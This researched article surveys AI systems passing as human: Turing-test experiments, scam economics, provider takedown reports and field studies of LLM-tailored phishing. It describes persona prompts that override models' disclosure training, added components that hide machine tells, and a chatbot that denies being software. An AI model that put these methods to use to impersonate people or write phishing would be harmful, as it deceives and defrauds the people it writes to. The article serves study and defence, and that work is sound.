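# AI systems that pass as human in text: fraud, covert marketing, detection and containment

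## What it means for an AI system to pass as human in text

An AI system passes as human in text when the person reading its messages believes that another person wrote them. In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of this ability, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with unseen partners and has to say which of them is a machine. For decades no program came close to passing, but in a recent version of the test, interrogators took one model for the human 73% of the time. Cameron Jones, who ran the experiments, attributes this result to prompts that brought out a human tone, humour and fallibility, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. Such a system is useful to fraudsters, sellers and political campaigners because much of their work is writing to strangers.

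### Models, prompts and weights

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, one of them is added to the text, and the process repeats. After this training, a model can continue any text fluently but converses poorly, so developers train it further to follow instructions, maintain a consistent character and refuse certain requests.

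Whoever deploys the model can also give it instructions that apply to the whole conversation. A persona prompt is a set of these instructions that describes a character, a background and a writing style. It does not change the model, so the same model can write as a tax adviser in one conversation and a lonely widower in another.

Many of the best-known models are hosted, which means they run on their provider's servers, where the provider can see how people use them and ban accounts. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers set by training, and run it on their own machines, where no provider monitors the conversations. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the gap between open-weight models and the leading closed ones at less than a year. A conversational skill that appears in a hosted model is therefore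 likely to appear in a downloadable one fairly soon.

### Three kinds of impersonation

Impersonation here means that an AI system presents itself as a human. The human may be an invented person, a specific real person, or a representative of a bank, company or authority.

Invented people are the easiest to produce because there is no original to match. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely based in Cambodia, whose advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist at a dating agency called "Klub Romantis". Another ChatGPT user, probably based in Russia, produced articles on African affairs, many of which were credited to "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name but no credible evidence that he existed. A seller could similarly invent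 a forum regular who praises a mattress he claims to have just bought. Using many such characters to make paid or coordinated opinion look like the independent views of ordinary people is called astroturfing.

An AI system that poses as a particular real person uses that person's reputation as well as their name. OpenAI banned accounts that posed as real attorneys and offered to recover money people had lost to other scammers. A commercial equivalent would be a product recommendation written in the name of a well-known reviewer, and a political equivalent would be a text message to voters signed by a candidate who never saw it.

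When someone poses as an institution's agent, the name they give hardly matters, because people trust the institution. The same false attorneys had a fake website for the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center that sent visitors to a Telegram account. In Argentina, articles written with ChatGPT appeared on Facebook pages posing as local news outlets, though the pages' administrators were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. A hypothetical example from sales is a shop's chat window where "Anna from customer care" is software that denies being software.

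Whether a persona imitates a real person or is invented matters mostly for what a suspicious recipient can do. Someone who doubts a bank clerk can ring the bank on a number they already have, and someone who doubts a friend can ask the friend. An invented stranger has no real counterpart to contact. Criminals also use both kinds together. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that ran dating profiles, fictitious investment experts, representatives of gambling platforms and false police officers at the same time.

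A chatbot that identifies itself as software does not pass as human, even if it has a first name and a warm manner. It may persuade or mislead in other ways, but its readers know that software is writing. In many intermediate cases, a human operator runs the deception and pastes in sentences that a model has drafted or translated. The reader is then corresponding with a real person, but not the one described, and that person could not have written the messages unaided.

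### Why a bare chatbot gives itself away

A commercial model connected to a messaging app does not by itself pass as a person. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in building an agent to pose as a new acquaintance on WhatsApp. In the week-long study that followed, the finished agent earned more trust than human partners did. A bare model replies immediately at any hour, in single blocks of long, faultless prose. It never writes first, and its replies do not reflect that a night has passed since the last message.

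These habits follow from how the program works. A model computes only when it receives input, so it can't get bored or wonder how a job interview went between messages. It has no access to the time unless someone supplies it. It can use only a limited stretch of text, its context window, and loses whatever falls outside it. Yet Gressel and colleagues observe that models also tend to be too consistent and logical, whereas people have quirks and lapses of memory. Providers train their models to disclose that they are AI, but in the models the team used, a standing instruction to the contrary overrode that training.

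Developers deal with the telltale signs by adding software around the model. A persona provides a life story to talk about. A memory component keeps the main points of earlier conversations for use in later ones. Timing components delay replies, give the character regular waking and sleeping hours, and let the system start conversations. A style component makes the messages shorter and less polished.

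Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, reached much the same list from the victim's side of the fraud. Their system, Chatterbox, poses as a potential victim under human supervision so that researchers can observe scammers. They wrote 37 personas, each with a fixed biography and a looser set of behavioural traits. The biography has to stay consistent because scammers probe it early and, by the team's account, invest effort only in someone whose identity stays coherent. Besides writing fluently, Chatterbox had to produce matching selfies and follow a conversation from one platform to another.

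Passing as human takes fewer tools in published text than in live chat, because an article or a comment has no reply time that must look human. Only the style can reveal that an AI wrote it. Some of the users OpenAI banned asked for text without long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. On one Ghanaian news site, removing the dashes left an article garbled.

### The stages of a conversational scam

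Fraud by conversation usually moves from contact to trust to extraction. Gressel and colleagues call these stages hook, line and sinker. OpenAI's investigators use the terms ping, zing and sting. "Zing" is broader than "line" because it covers any strong emotion, including alarm at an unpaid bill, and it can occur in the same message as the first contact.

Types of fraud differ in how long the middle stage lasts. Spokoyny and colleagues distinguish three kinds: lures that work in a message or two, such as false lottery wins and parcel fees; technical-support frauds, which need a sustained session but rarely go on for weeks; and schemes that cultivate a victim for weeks or months. The best-known long scheme is romance-baiting, also called pig butchering, in which the scammer builds a relationship over weeks of chat and then steers the victim into a fake investment.

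In one conversation that Chatterbox recorded, a stranger complimented the decoy's posts on Truth Social and introduced herself as a Ukrainian beautician. After five days and only a dozen messages, she proposed moving to another messenger. She then sent daily greetings and photographs, talked about meals and exercise, and casually mentioned an article about bitcoin. By the twelfth day she was pressing the decoy to install a trading app. The researchers installed nothing and ended the exchange after 28 days, and she wrote that she was very worried about him.

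The first two stages of a scam, contact and trust, are nearly all text work. To make contact, operators write profiles, advertisements and opening lines, then ask a few questions about job, family and savings to decide whether the target is worth pursuing. To build trust, they chat with the target for weeks, much of the time from scripts and often in a language they do not speak. Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed 145 insiders of scam operations, mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of them worked on contact and trust. Text work can therefore occupy most of a scam operation's staff, but the 87% figure is a poor guide to the exact share elsewhere because it covers a single division, reconstructed from insiders' accounts and confirmed staffing data.

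Extraction differs from the earlier stages because it requires a fake trading platform, accounts to receive the money and a way to launder it, as well as messages with invented fees and urgent deadlines. OpenAI's cases include forged legal notices and membership cards made with its models. The insiders said that workers hand the victim to senior staff at this stage because a clumsy reply could waste weeks of preparation.

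### What a conversation costs

Before language models, every one of those messages took somebody's time, which limited how many conversations a scammer could keep going and how long he could spend on each. Honest sellers face the same limit, which is why customers who place large orders get a personal sales representative and those who place small ones get mass mailings.

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) analyzes how the limit affects a fraudster's choices. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why scammers still named Nigeria long after "Nigerian scam" had become a common term for this kind of fraud. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised fortune and another 34% named a different West African country. Scammers who could invent stories about stolen millions and wicked in-laws could surely have chosen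 somewhere else.

His answer treats the scammer as someone with a sorting problem. Suppose that a share *d* of the population would pay in the end, that each of these people yields a net gain *G*, and that pursuing anyone who does not pay costs *C*. Pursuing everybody makes a profit only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

If one person in a hundred would pay, pursuing everyone is profitable only when the gain from a success exceeds 99 times the cost of a failure. Few frauds meet that condition, so the scammer has to choose whom to pursue, which is hard because gullibility isn't visible from outside. The rarer the victims, the more selective the scammer must be. In one of Herley's examples, a success earns nine times what a failure costs, and the scammer is fairly good at telling potential victims from other people. When potential victims make up a tenth of the population, the most profitable strategy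 catches about 8% of all people. When they make up a hundredth, it catches 0.34%, a drop by a factor of 24.

A scam email that most people find ridiculous puts off those who would have replied but then grown suspicious and dropped out before paying. This helps the scammer because sending the email costs almost nothing, while each reply begins a long and laborious correspondence. A more plausible email would bring in more replies, and even more victims, but less profit, because the scammer would spend too much time on people who never pay.

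Scammers have less reason to make their messages absurd as *C*, the cost of a failed conversation, falls. If a successful scam gains $1,000 and a failed conversation costs $20, pursuing everyone is profitable only if more than about one person in 51 is a potential victim. If the cost falls to 20 cents, the threshold drops to about one in 5,001. Herley notes that at zero cost there is little reason for restraint, as with spam. Machine-written text brings the cost of conversation closer to zero, since a model can compose a tailored phishing email (a fraudulent message meant to make its recipient click or give up information) for a fraction of a cent.

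Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argued in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that the labour of persuading victims, rather than a shortage of first replies, had held scams back. They predicted that a subtler scammer would find far more victims than the people who believe Nigerian prince emails. The software engineer Manish Goregaokar makes a similar case in *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems in which he talks with the writer Patrick McKenzie. His example is a false employer that puts a programmer through several rounds of interviews to capture one login. The scheme does not require a language model, but without one it costs too much to use on an ordinary person.

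How far the cost has fallen is less clear than the argument suggests. In interviews from late 2024 into 2025, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for model use. Criminals must also still get the money from the victim, a step that Herley himself stresses is hard to automate. A false lead who drops out at the first transfer still wastes a senior operator's time. Scammers would therefore probably still screen prospects, but later in the process. They would open with plausible messages, have a model run the long courtship, and screen strictly just before a human takes over.

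Herley's model also suggests that people could defend against scams by flooding scammers with prospects who will never pay. When victims are already very rare, making them ten times rarer among prospects can cut the number caught by a factor of thousands. Language models make decoys such as Chatterbox cheap to run, but they also lower scammers' costs of keeping up a conversation with a decoy.

### Where the evidence comes from

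Herley's paper derives in theory what a profit-seeking fraudster should do, without measuring anyone's actual profits. Laboratory experiments compare people and models directly by putting them into the same conversations, but the participants are volunteers with no savings at stake. In field experiments, researchers send simulated phishing messages to people doing their ordinary work and count the clicks. Interviews with scam workers who got out or agreed to talk give an inside view of the organisations. Providers' reports draw on what offenders typed into hosted models, so they miss any use of downloaded ones, and OpenAI repeatedly cautions that it cannot verify the earnings scammers mention. Decoy systems record frauds as they happen, up to the point of payment, but no payment is made. The evidence on detection comes from tests on texts whose origin the researchers already know, and the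 evidence on disclosure duties is the wording of the laws.

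## Experiments on whether people can tell a model from a person

Researchers use two main forms of Turing's test, and the same score means different things in each. In the two-party form, an interrogator chats with one witness, then decides whether it is a person or a machine. In the three-party form, Turing's original version, the interrogator chats with two witnesses at once, one human and one machine, and must pick the human.

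A three-party test is harder for a machine to pass than a two-party test. An interrogator who takes everyone for human would pass every machine in a two-party test. In a three-party test, he has to reject one of the two witnesses, so if he can't tell them apart, he takes the machine for the human only half the time. He can also compare the machine with a real person, whereas a two-party interrogator has only a general idea of how people write.

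Jones and his colleague Benjamin Bergen ran an earlier two-party experiment in 2024. After five minutes of chat, interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, which is close to chance. They judged real people to be human more often, 67% of the time, according to *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025).

### Jones and Bergen's three-party tests

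The 73% figure for GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, comes from three-party experiments that Jones and Bergen (2025) first reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The journal article, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a further study with longer chats. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators picked out older language models more than 90% of the time.

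Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each of the 284 participants played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators saw the two chats side by side and had up to five minutes, enough for about eight short messages in each chat. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that interrogators could not identify the machine by its speed.

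The table shows how often interrogators picked each system as the human, across 1,023 games.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

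The experiment included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check whether interrogators were choosing at random. A machine passes when interrogators do no better than chance, so careless interrogators who clicked at random would also give it a pass. But random clicking would have led them to pick ELIZA as the human half the time, which did not happen.

A rate of 50% means that interrogators could not tell the machine from the person. GPT-4.5's 73% means they were wrong in nearly three games out of four, more often than guessing would explain. They noticed some difference between the witnesses but mistook the machine's writing for the person's. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. GPT-4.5 was distinguishable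 from a human in the sense that an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time, but that does little to help a fraud victim. LLaMa, an open-weight model, was closer to indistinguishable at 56%.

The persona prompt doubled the rate at which interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Both prompts told the models to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave them recent news and facts that participants would share, such as the course timetable. The persona prompt also told them to act as a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

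Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so their headline figures reflect a good prompt rather than a typical one. I would not discount the figures much for this, because a scam operation can also try several prompts and keep the best.

### What the interrogators asked

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, and asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, whereas Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry.

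Interrogators were most often right when they wrote something strange, such as a string of nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions. Few did either, and those who did may simply have been better judges. Questions about the weather or human experience were among the least useful. The models have trained on a great deal of human writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

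Interrogators mostly explained their verdicts by citing writing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%). They were more accurate when they considered how a witness handled questions, such as by always turning them back on the interrogator, or when they noticed that a witness did not know something any AI would know. That witness was usually the human. Similar reasoning contributed to ELIZA's few successes, as some interrogators picked it as the human because they did not think an AI would be so rude.

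Age, knowledge of language models and frequent chatbot use did not consistently predict participants' accuracy. The undergraduates were more accurate than the Prolific workers with almost every type of question, perhaps because they could judge whether a witness knew the campus and its slang, but they still usually chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gives 557 pairs of the experiment's transcripts to automated judges.

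### Longer chats

The first experiments had a five-minute limit, and interrogators did better against LLaMa in longer games, which suggested that more time might help. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a further study in which all games lasted 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Over 396 games, 205 Prolific workers picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

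Even with the extra time, people could not reliably identify the machine. But GPT-5's 59% is well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 reached with Prolific workers in the shorter test, and it is only marginally above chance. Because both the model and the time limit changed, the study can't show which lowered the rate. It does suggest that newer models are not automatically more convincing.

A Finnish experiment ran even longer and used a more recent model. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to identify the model because models have far less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In earlier research of this kind, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

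In May 2026, 36 people each questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, with no time limit. In their final judgements, 17 (47%) were correct, 16 (44%) were incorrect, and three were too unsure to count either way. Segersven and Henttonen had said in advance that a result no different from chance would count as a pass, so the model passed.

The experiment's design weakens this result. There were only 33 decided verdicts, so the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The experiment also did not include a weak program like ELIZA to test whether the judges could catch a poor imitation. Although the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, participants answered questions as well as asking them, and the average judge asked only about five.

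After the San Diego experiments, Bergen told UC San Diego that models could appear human-like but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own persona. They described the experiment to it, asked for a suitable prompt, and used the result, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. The person running the system may therefore no longer need to work out how to make a model seem human.

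### Cues that help and cues that mislead

The Finnish judges relied heavily on language and wrongly assumed that a model could not write casually. In 23 exchanges, a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Only two of those judgements were correct, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. Judges did somewhat better when they looked for a personal history or probed the known limits of language models.

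The opposite advice worked in a study of simulated patients for medical training. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, showed 50 psychology students 20 written dialogues between a doctor and a patient. Doctors had played the patient in half of them and GPT-4o in the other half. Some of the students first read a short hint that computer-generated answers tend to be more formal, sometimes longer, and free of filler words such as "um". Accuracy was 55% without the hint and 68% with it, and the share of machine dialogues that students recognised rose from 32% to 52%.

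GPT-4o was recognizable by its formality because its instructions described a patient's illness and history but did not give it a casual style. Looking for formality would probably have misled the Finnish judges, because their opponent's persona wrote like someone typing on a phone. A rule of thumb about style stops working once the person running the model writes a prompt to counter it, which takes a few minutes.

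People were better at spotting the machines in a group test that used small, open-weight models. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 model-driven participants into chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time and asked everyone to name the humans. The people's overall accuracy was 72%, but half of the participants they named as human were models, and they failed to identify about a third of the real humans.

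The models in this test wrote messages more than three times as long as the humans', which averaged 5.3 words, and made about half as many spelling mistakes. The model people found hardest to spot, a mid-sized Qwen model, also came closest to the human rate of misspelling. The test had only four models and 17 people, so this may be a coincidence.

### Imitating someone the judge knows

All of these systems posed as invented people to strangers. Someone who impersonates a victim's brother or boss has a different problem, because the victim knows how the real person writes.

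*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called the Personal Imitation Game, in which an interrogator chats with two participants who both claim to be the same acquaintance and has to pick the real one. The first games involved only people, in ten groups of three who knew each other well. Interrogators identified the right person in 17 of 30 games, which is not significantly better than chance. It seems to be hard to recognise a friend from ten minutes of text when the impostor is another friend.

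The team then built a system to imitate its lead author. For each reply, it searched an archive of some 434,000 messages from about ten years of his conversations and passed relevant excerpts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model also received his autobiography, the results of a personality test and a description of his writing habits. The team did not retrain the model, and each call to it cost about four cents.

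Twenty of his friends took part, and the researchers did not tell them beforehand that any player was an AI. In 10 games, the system competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and interrogators picked the system seven times. In 20 games, it competed with the author himself, and they again picked it seven times. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The true rate against the author could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57%, so the system may have been nearly indistinguishable from him or clearly less convincing.

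The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. Several noticed that the system overdid the author's style, using too many emojis and repeating the same greeting in the same format. It also didn't push back when someone called it incompetent, although he would have. In one game, the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the interrogator had been to a bachelor party. The system had access to the same exchange but did not follow up on it.

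An ordinary victim could ask an impostor about things only the real person would be likely to know, which these interrogators could not do. The game kept players to a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that nobody could ask what they had given the author for his birthday. A real impostor would also have to obtain the material. Someone who took over a messaging account might get the archive, but the author himself supplied the autobiography and the personality test.

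Wellyanto and colleagues also cite the Individual Turing Test, a project in which current methods failed to fool people who knew the target but did far better with strangers. The evidence so far suggests that a model can imitate a particular person well enough to fool a colleague or a distant contact, but is less reliable at fooling a close friend. Gemini 1.5 Pro was already an old model when the study appeared, so a newer one might do better.

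### The test that reached the opposite verdict

Temtsin and colleagues argue that none of the tests earlier researchers reported as passes followed Turing's instructions. Turing began with a game in which an interrogator has to tell a man pretending to be a woman from a real woman. A machine then takes the man's place, and it passes if interrogators go wrong as often as they did with the man, whether or not they do better than chance. Turing also set no time limit for the game. Temtsin and colleagues think the usual five minutes comes from a separate prediction he made.

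Temtsin and colleagues ran two games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, one in which interrogators had to identify a man and one in which they had to identify a computer running GPT-4-Turbo. Each game was played 37 times with no time limit, and computer science and philosophy students were excluded as interrogators of the computer. Interrogators identified the man in 43% of games, while all but one of the 37 identified the computer. The games with the computer lasted 14 minutes on average. The researchers concluded that the model had failed and that public concern about thinking machines was unwarranted.

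They attribute much of the disagreement with Jones and Bergen to the time limit. I doubt that it explains much. Their analysis found no significant effect of a game's length on whether the interrogator was right, but interrogators misidentified the computer only once, so it could hardly have detected an effect. Jones and Bergen's later study also gave interrogators 15 minutes, slightly longer than the average game in Canterbury, and both language models still passed.

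The model and its prompt are more likely causes. GPT-4-Turbo is older than the language models in Jones and Bergen's three-party tests, and its prompt asked for formal language, nearly the opposite of the slangy persona that worked in San Diego. Jones and Bergen's interrogators also identified GPT-4o, a related model given no persona, in 79% of games after only five minutes. The two teams' results mostly agree that people can usually identify a model of that generation when it writes like an assistant.

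Researchers still disagree about what a pass should require, but the choice of benchmark makes little practical difference here. Interrogators' accuracy in the man-and-woman game did not differ significantly from chance, and Temtsin and colleagues themselves suggest that 50% could serve as a standard that takes fewer resources to apply.

### Volunteers, old models and suspicious judges

The interrogators in most of these studies had little reason to try hard. The undergraduates in San Diego received course credit, and the Prolific workers received a fee. Jones and Bergen say that rewards for accuracy might make people more discerning. More than 1.5 million people played an online game called Human or Not for fun, holding two-minute chats and then guessing whether their partner was human. Wellyanto and colleagues report that players who had been talking to a bot guessed correctly only 60%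 of the time. No one has tested experts who stand to lose money if they are wrong.

Most of the models are also out of date, since providers replace them faster than journals publish. The most recent is ChatGPT 5.2, in the Finnish study. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), a much larger project, collected 72,191 judgements of 37 AI systems on six tasks, including conversation, and reports that the gap between humans and machines is closing. The older results are therefore more likely to understate than to overstate what current models can do, though GPT-5's modest score is a reason not to assume steady improvement.

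These tests differ most from a scam in what the reader expects. An interrogator knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine and is trying to find it. The target of a scam has only one conversation, with no human to compare it to, and usually has no reason to suspect a machine. Wellyanto and colleagues say of their own game that an impersonator that gets past a suspicious judge should pass more easily in everyday chat, because people ordinarily believe that others are who they say they are.

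Of the participants in these experiments, the author's friends were the closest to unsuspecting targets. They knew that one player was an impostor, but not that it might be a machine. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player could have been an AI, only six of the 20 said they had suspected it, and the question may have prompted some of those answers.

Test scores therefore probably understate how often a model would pass as human with someone who is not looking for one. For example, GPT-4o without a persona scored 21% because about four out of five interrogators chose the real person when asked to pick between the two, so the score does not show that four out of five scam targets would notice the model. The scores are a worse guide to the later stages of a fraud, because a request for money gives the target a reason to become suspicious, and the witnesses in these experiments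 did not have to ask for anything.

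## Field experiments with phishing messages

A phishing email only has to seem genuine until the recipient clicks a link. In spear phishing, the sender tailors each message to its recipient, for example by mentioning their job or a current project. Researchers have run field experiments in which a language model does the tailoring. Each simulated email contains a unique link so that they can count how many recipients click.

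### The Braunschweig experiment

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of email on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular training against phishing. Earlier experiments of this size had sent the same text to everyone.

The team searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. For most of these people, language models condensed the search results into a profile, chose a suitable sender from a list of invented ones, and wrote an email, often a conference invitation or a proposal to collaborate. The team had downloaded these fairly small models and ran them on its own hardware.

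For 100 randomly chosen people, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing did the same job by hand, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. The remaining staff received one of two generic emails, either a password notice that the team adapted from the university's earlier training exercises or a staff survey invitation written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
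|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by an expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for the emails tailored by models because they divided the 330 clicks by the 3,310 emails sent. They calculated the other three rates from emails delivered, which would make this one 10.4%.

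The expert's emails worked more than twice as well as the models'. They went to only 99 people, so the expert's true rate could plausibly be between about 17% and 34%, but even 17% is well above the models' 10.4%. The researchers treat the expert's result as an upper bound for better models, but it may not be one, since someone with more than seven minutes per message could presumably do better.

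The two generic emails had nearly the same click rate, but this is weak evidence that models and people write equally good phishing emails. Each rate comes from a single email, the topics differed, and staff may have recognised the password notice from earlier exercises. A separate university study of about 9,000 people is better evidence. In it, model-written emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation were as effective as those written by communications professionals, according to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026).

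### How much tailoring added

Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring almost tripled the click rate, but they compared different kinds of people. Everyone who received a tailored email had some public information online, while about 85% of those who received a generic one had none. People without public information clicked less on the generic emails, perhaps because more of their accounts were inactive. More of the emails sent to them also failed to arrive.

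The team had anticipated this problem and sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. The table compares these people with those who received emails tailored by models, grouped by the length of the profile the models wrote about them. It combines the two generic emails because the groups are small.

| Length of profile | Clicked on tailored email | Clicked on generic email |
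|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| All | 10.4% | 5.9% |

Among comparable people, tailoring raised the click rate by about three-quarters. If the tailored messages are compared only with the model-written survey invitation, which 6.8% of these people clicked on, the difference could be due to chance. Tailoring probably helps, but by less than the headline figure.

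### Why more information did not help

People with the longest profiles were half as likely as everyone else to click on a tailored email. Their click rate was barely higher than the rate for generic emails, so tailoring seems to have had almost no effect on them.

Czybik and colleagues attribute this to how the models handled the material. When a model had little information, it repeated those few facts closely in the email, but when it had more, it paraphrased, dropped details and strayed from the person's actual work. They measured how many words the search results, profiles and emails had in common, and found the least overlap in the group with long profiles.

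Some of these differences are tiny. The typical email repeated 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a short or medium one, which can hardly explain why the click rate halved. The generic emails better support the explanation. If people with long profiles were simply more careful, they should also have clicked less on the generic emails, but they clicked as often as people with short profiles (10 out of 183 in each group). The experiment can't rule out another possibility, that prominent academics receive so many dubious conference invitations that they ignore them, while a password notice still gets their attention.

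A survey of 180 American workers suggests that the accuracy of the personal details in a phishing email matters more than their number. For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked the workers about their jobs and had GPT-4o write each of them eight phishing emails, using four levels of detail. When the model was given only the person's workplace, participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. When it was also given their name, job title, duties, a colleague's name and a shared project, the figure rose to 43.0%.

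Extra information made the emails in this survey more convincing, probably because it came from the participants themselves and was mostly correct. Emails lost credibility when the model added details of its own. One participant became suspicious of a message about lesson plans because their job did not involve any. Others objected that a colleague would have sent the request through Microsoft Teams or phoned. Participants knew that every email was fake, so their answers show which messages they found plausible but are a poor guide to how often they would click in practice.

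Francia and colleagues also found that, among people who said they would not click, the share who would report the emails as phishing fell from 37% to 28% as the emails became more detailed. More people said they would just delete them. An organisation's security team might therefore hear less about tailored attacks, even from employees who avoid them.

### A smaller experiment with much higher click rates

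Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited 101 people through flyers and emails at universities, offering a $5 gift card or a donation, and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25. In the control group, which received an email adapted from ordinary spam, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% when people checked the AI's work and sometimes edited it.

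Heiding and colleagues conclude that the automated emails matched those of human experts, which seems to contradict the Braunschweig result. But their experts wrote a single email, an invitation to join a multidisciplinary research project, and sent it to the whole group. The experiment therefore compared AI emails tailored to each person with one expert email targeted at the group. In Braunschweig, the expert wrote to each person separately and did far better than the models.

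A formatting mistake also affected the experts' email. In 11 of the 24 copies, the link covered the last few lines of text instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The mistake may have raised the click rate by making the link easier to hit, but the numbers are too small to be sure. All the click rates are imprecise because the groups were small, and the true rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%.

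Generic emails also drew more clicks in Heiding's study than in Braunschweig, at 12% compared with about 4%. Tailoring can't explain that difference, so the people and the setting must account for part of it. Heiding's participants had volunteered to receive emails, which the sign-up form described as targeted marketing. Many were students, and the emails offered things students want, such as research positions. One person who clicked was already applying to similar programmes. In Braunschweig, the university had announced a phishing exercise a week in advance and told staff to delete anything suspicious.

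The automated system also had two advantages over the one in Braunschweig. Participants had stated their university and field, which made them easy to find online, and the system built an accurate and sufficiently detailed profile in 88% of cases. It also used stronger hosted models, mainly GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the Braunschweig team tried ChatGPT on a few people who had consented, it wrote better profiles than the team's downloaded models had. Because the two experiments differ in all these ways, no one can say how much each difference contributed.

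GPT-4 had done worse than human writers in 2023, when Heiding and other colleagues tested it on 112 participants. Czybik and colleagues report that its emails reached click rates of up to 44%, compared with up to 79% for emails that people wrote using psychological manipulation techniques.

### Whether recipients can tell who wrote a message

The email experiments counted clicks, but Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024) also asked about authorship in a small study of text messages, *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*. They collected details about the work, hobbies and social media posts of 25 people. Each person then ranked 12 tailored messages by how convincing they were and marked the ones they would have clicked on. GPT-4 wrote half of the messages and cybersecurity students wrote the other half.

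The estimated probability of a click was 28.0% for GPT-4's messages and 21.3% for the students', a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the researchers revealed that an AI had written some of the messages, participants identified the author correctly 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Some thought emojis suggested an AI author, while others thought they suggested a human one because they doubted an AI could use them.

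A text message of two or three sentences gives a reader few clues about who wrote it, so this result is less surprising than those from long conversations. A message's topic affected clicking much more than its author did. Participants had a 38% chance of clicking on messages about their jobs, compared with 19% for hobbies and 17% for social media posts.

### The price of a click

Czybik and colleagues put the budget for their tailored emails at $150, or about 45 cents for each of the 330 clicks. They also give a cost of three cents per email, but at that rate the 3,310 emails would cost only $99, not $150. The lower rate comes from a separate calculation for all 4,010 people with public information, which includes $20 for web searches and about $100 to rent a graphics processor for 50 hours. At three cents per email, a click costs about 30 cents. Neither estimate includes the work of building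 the system.

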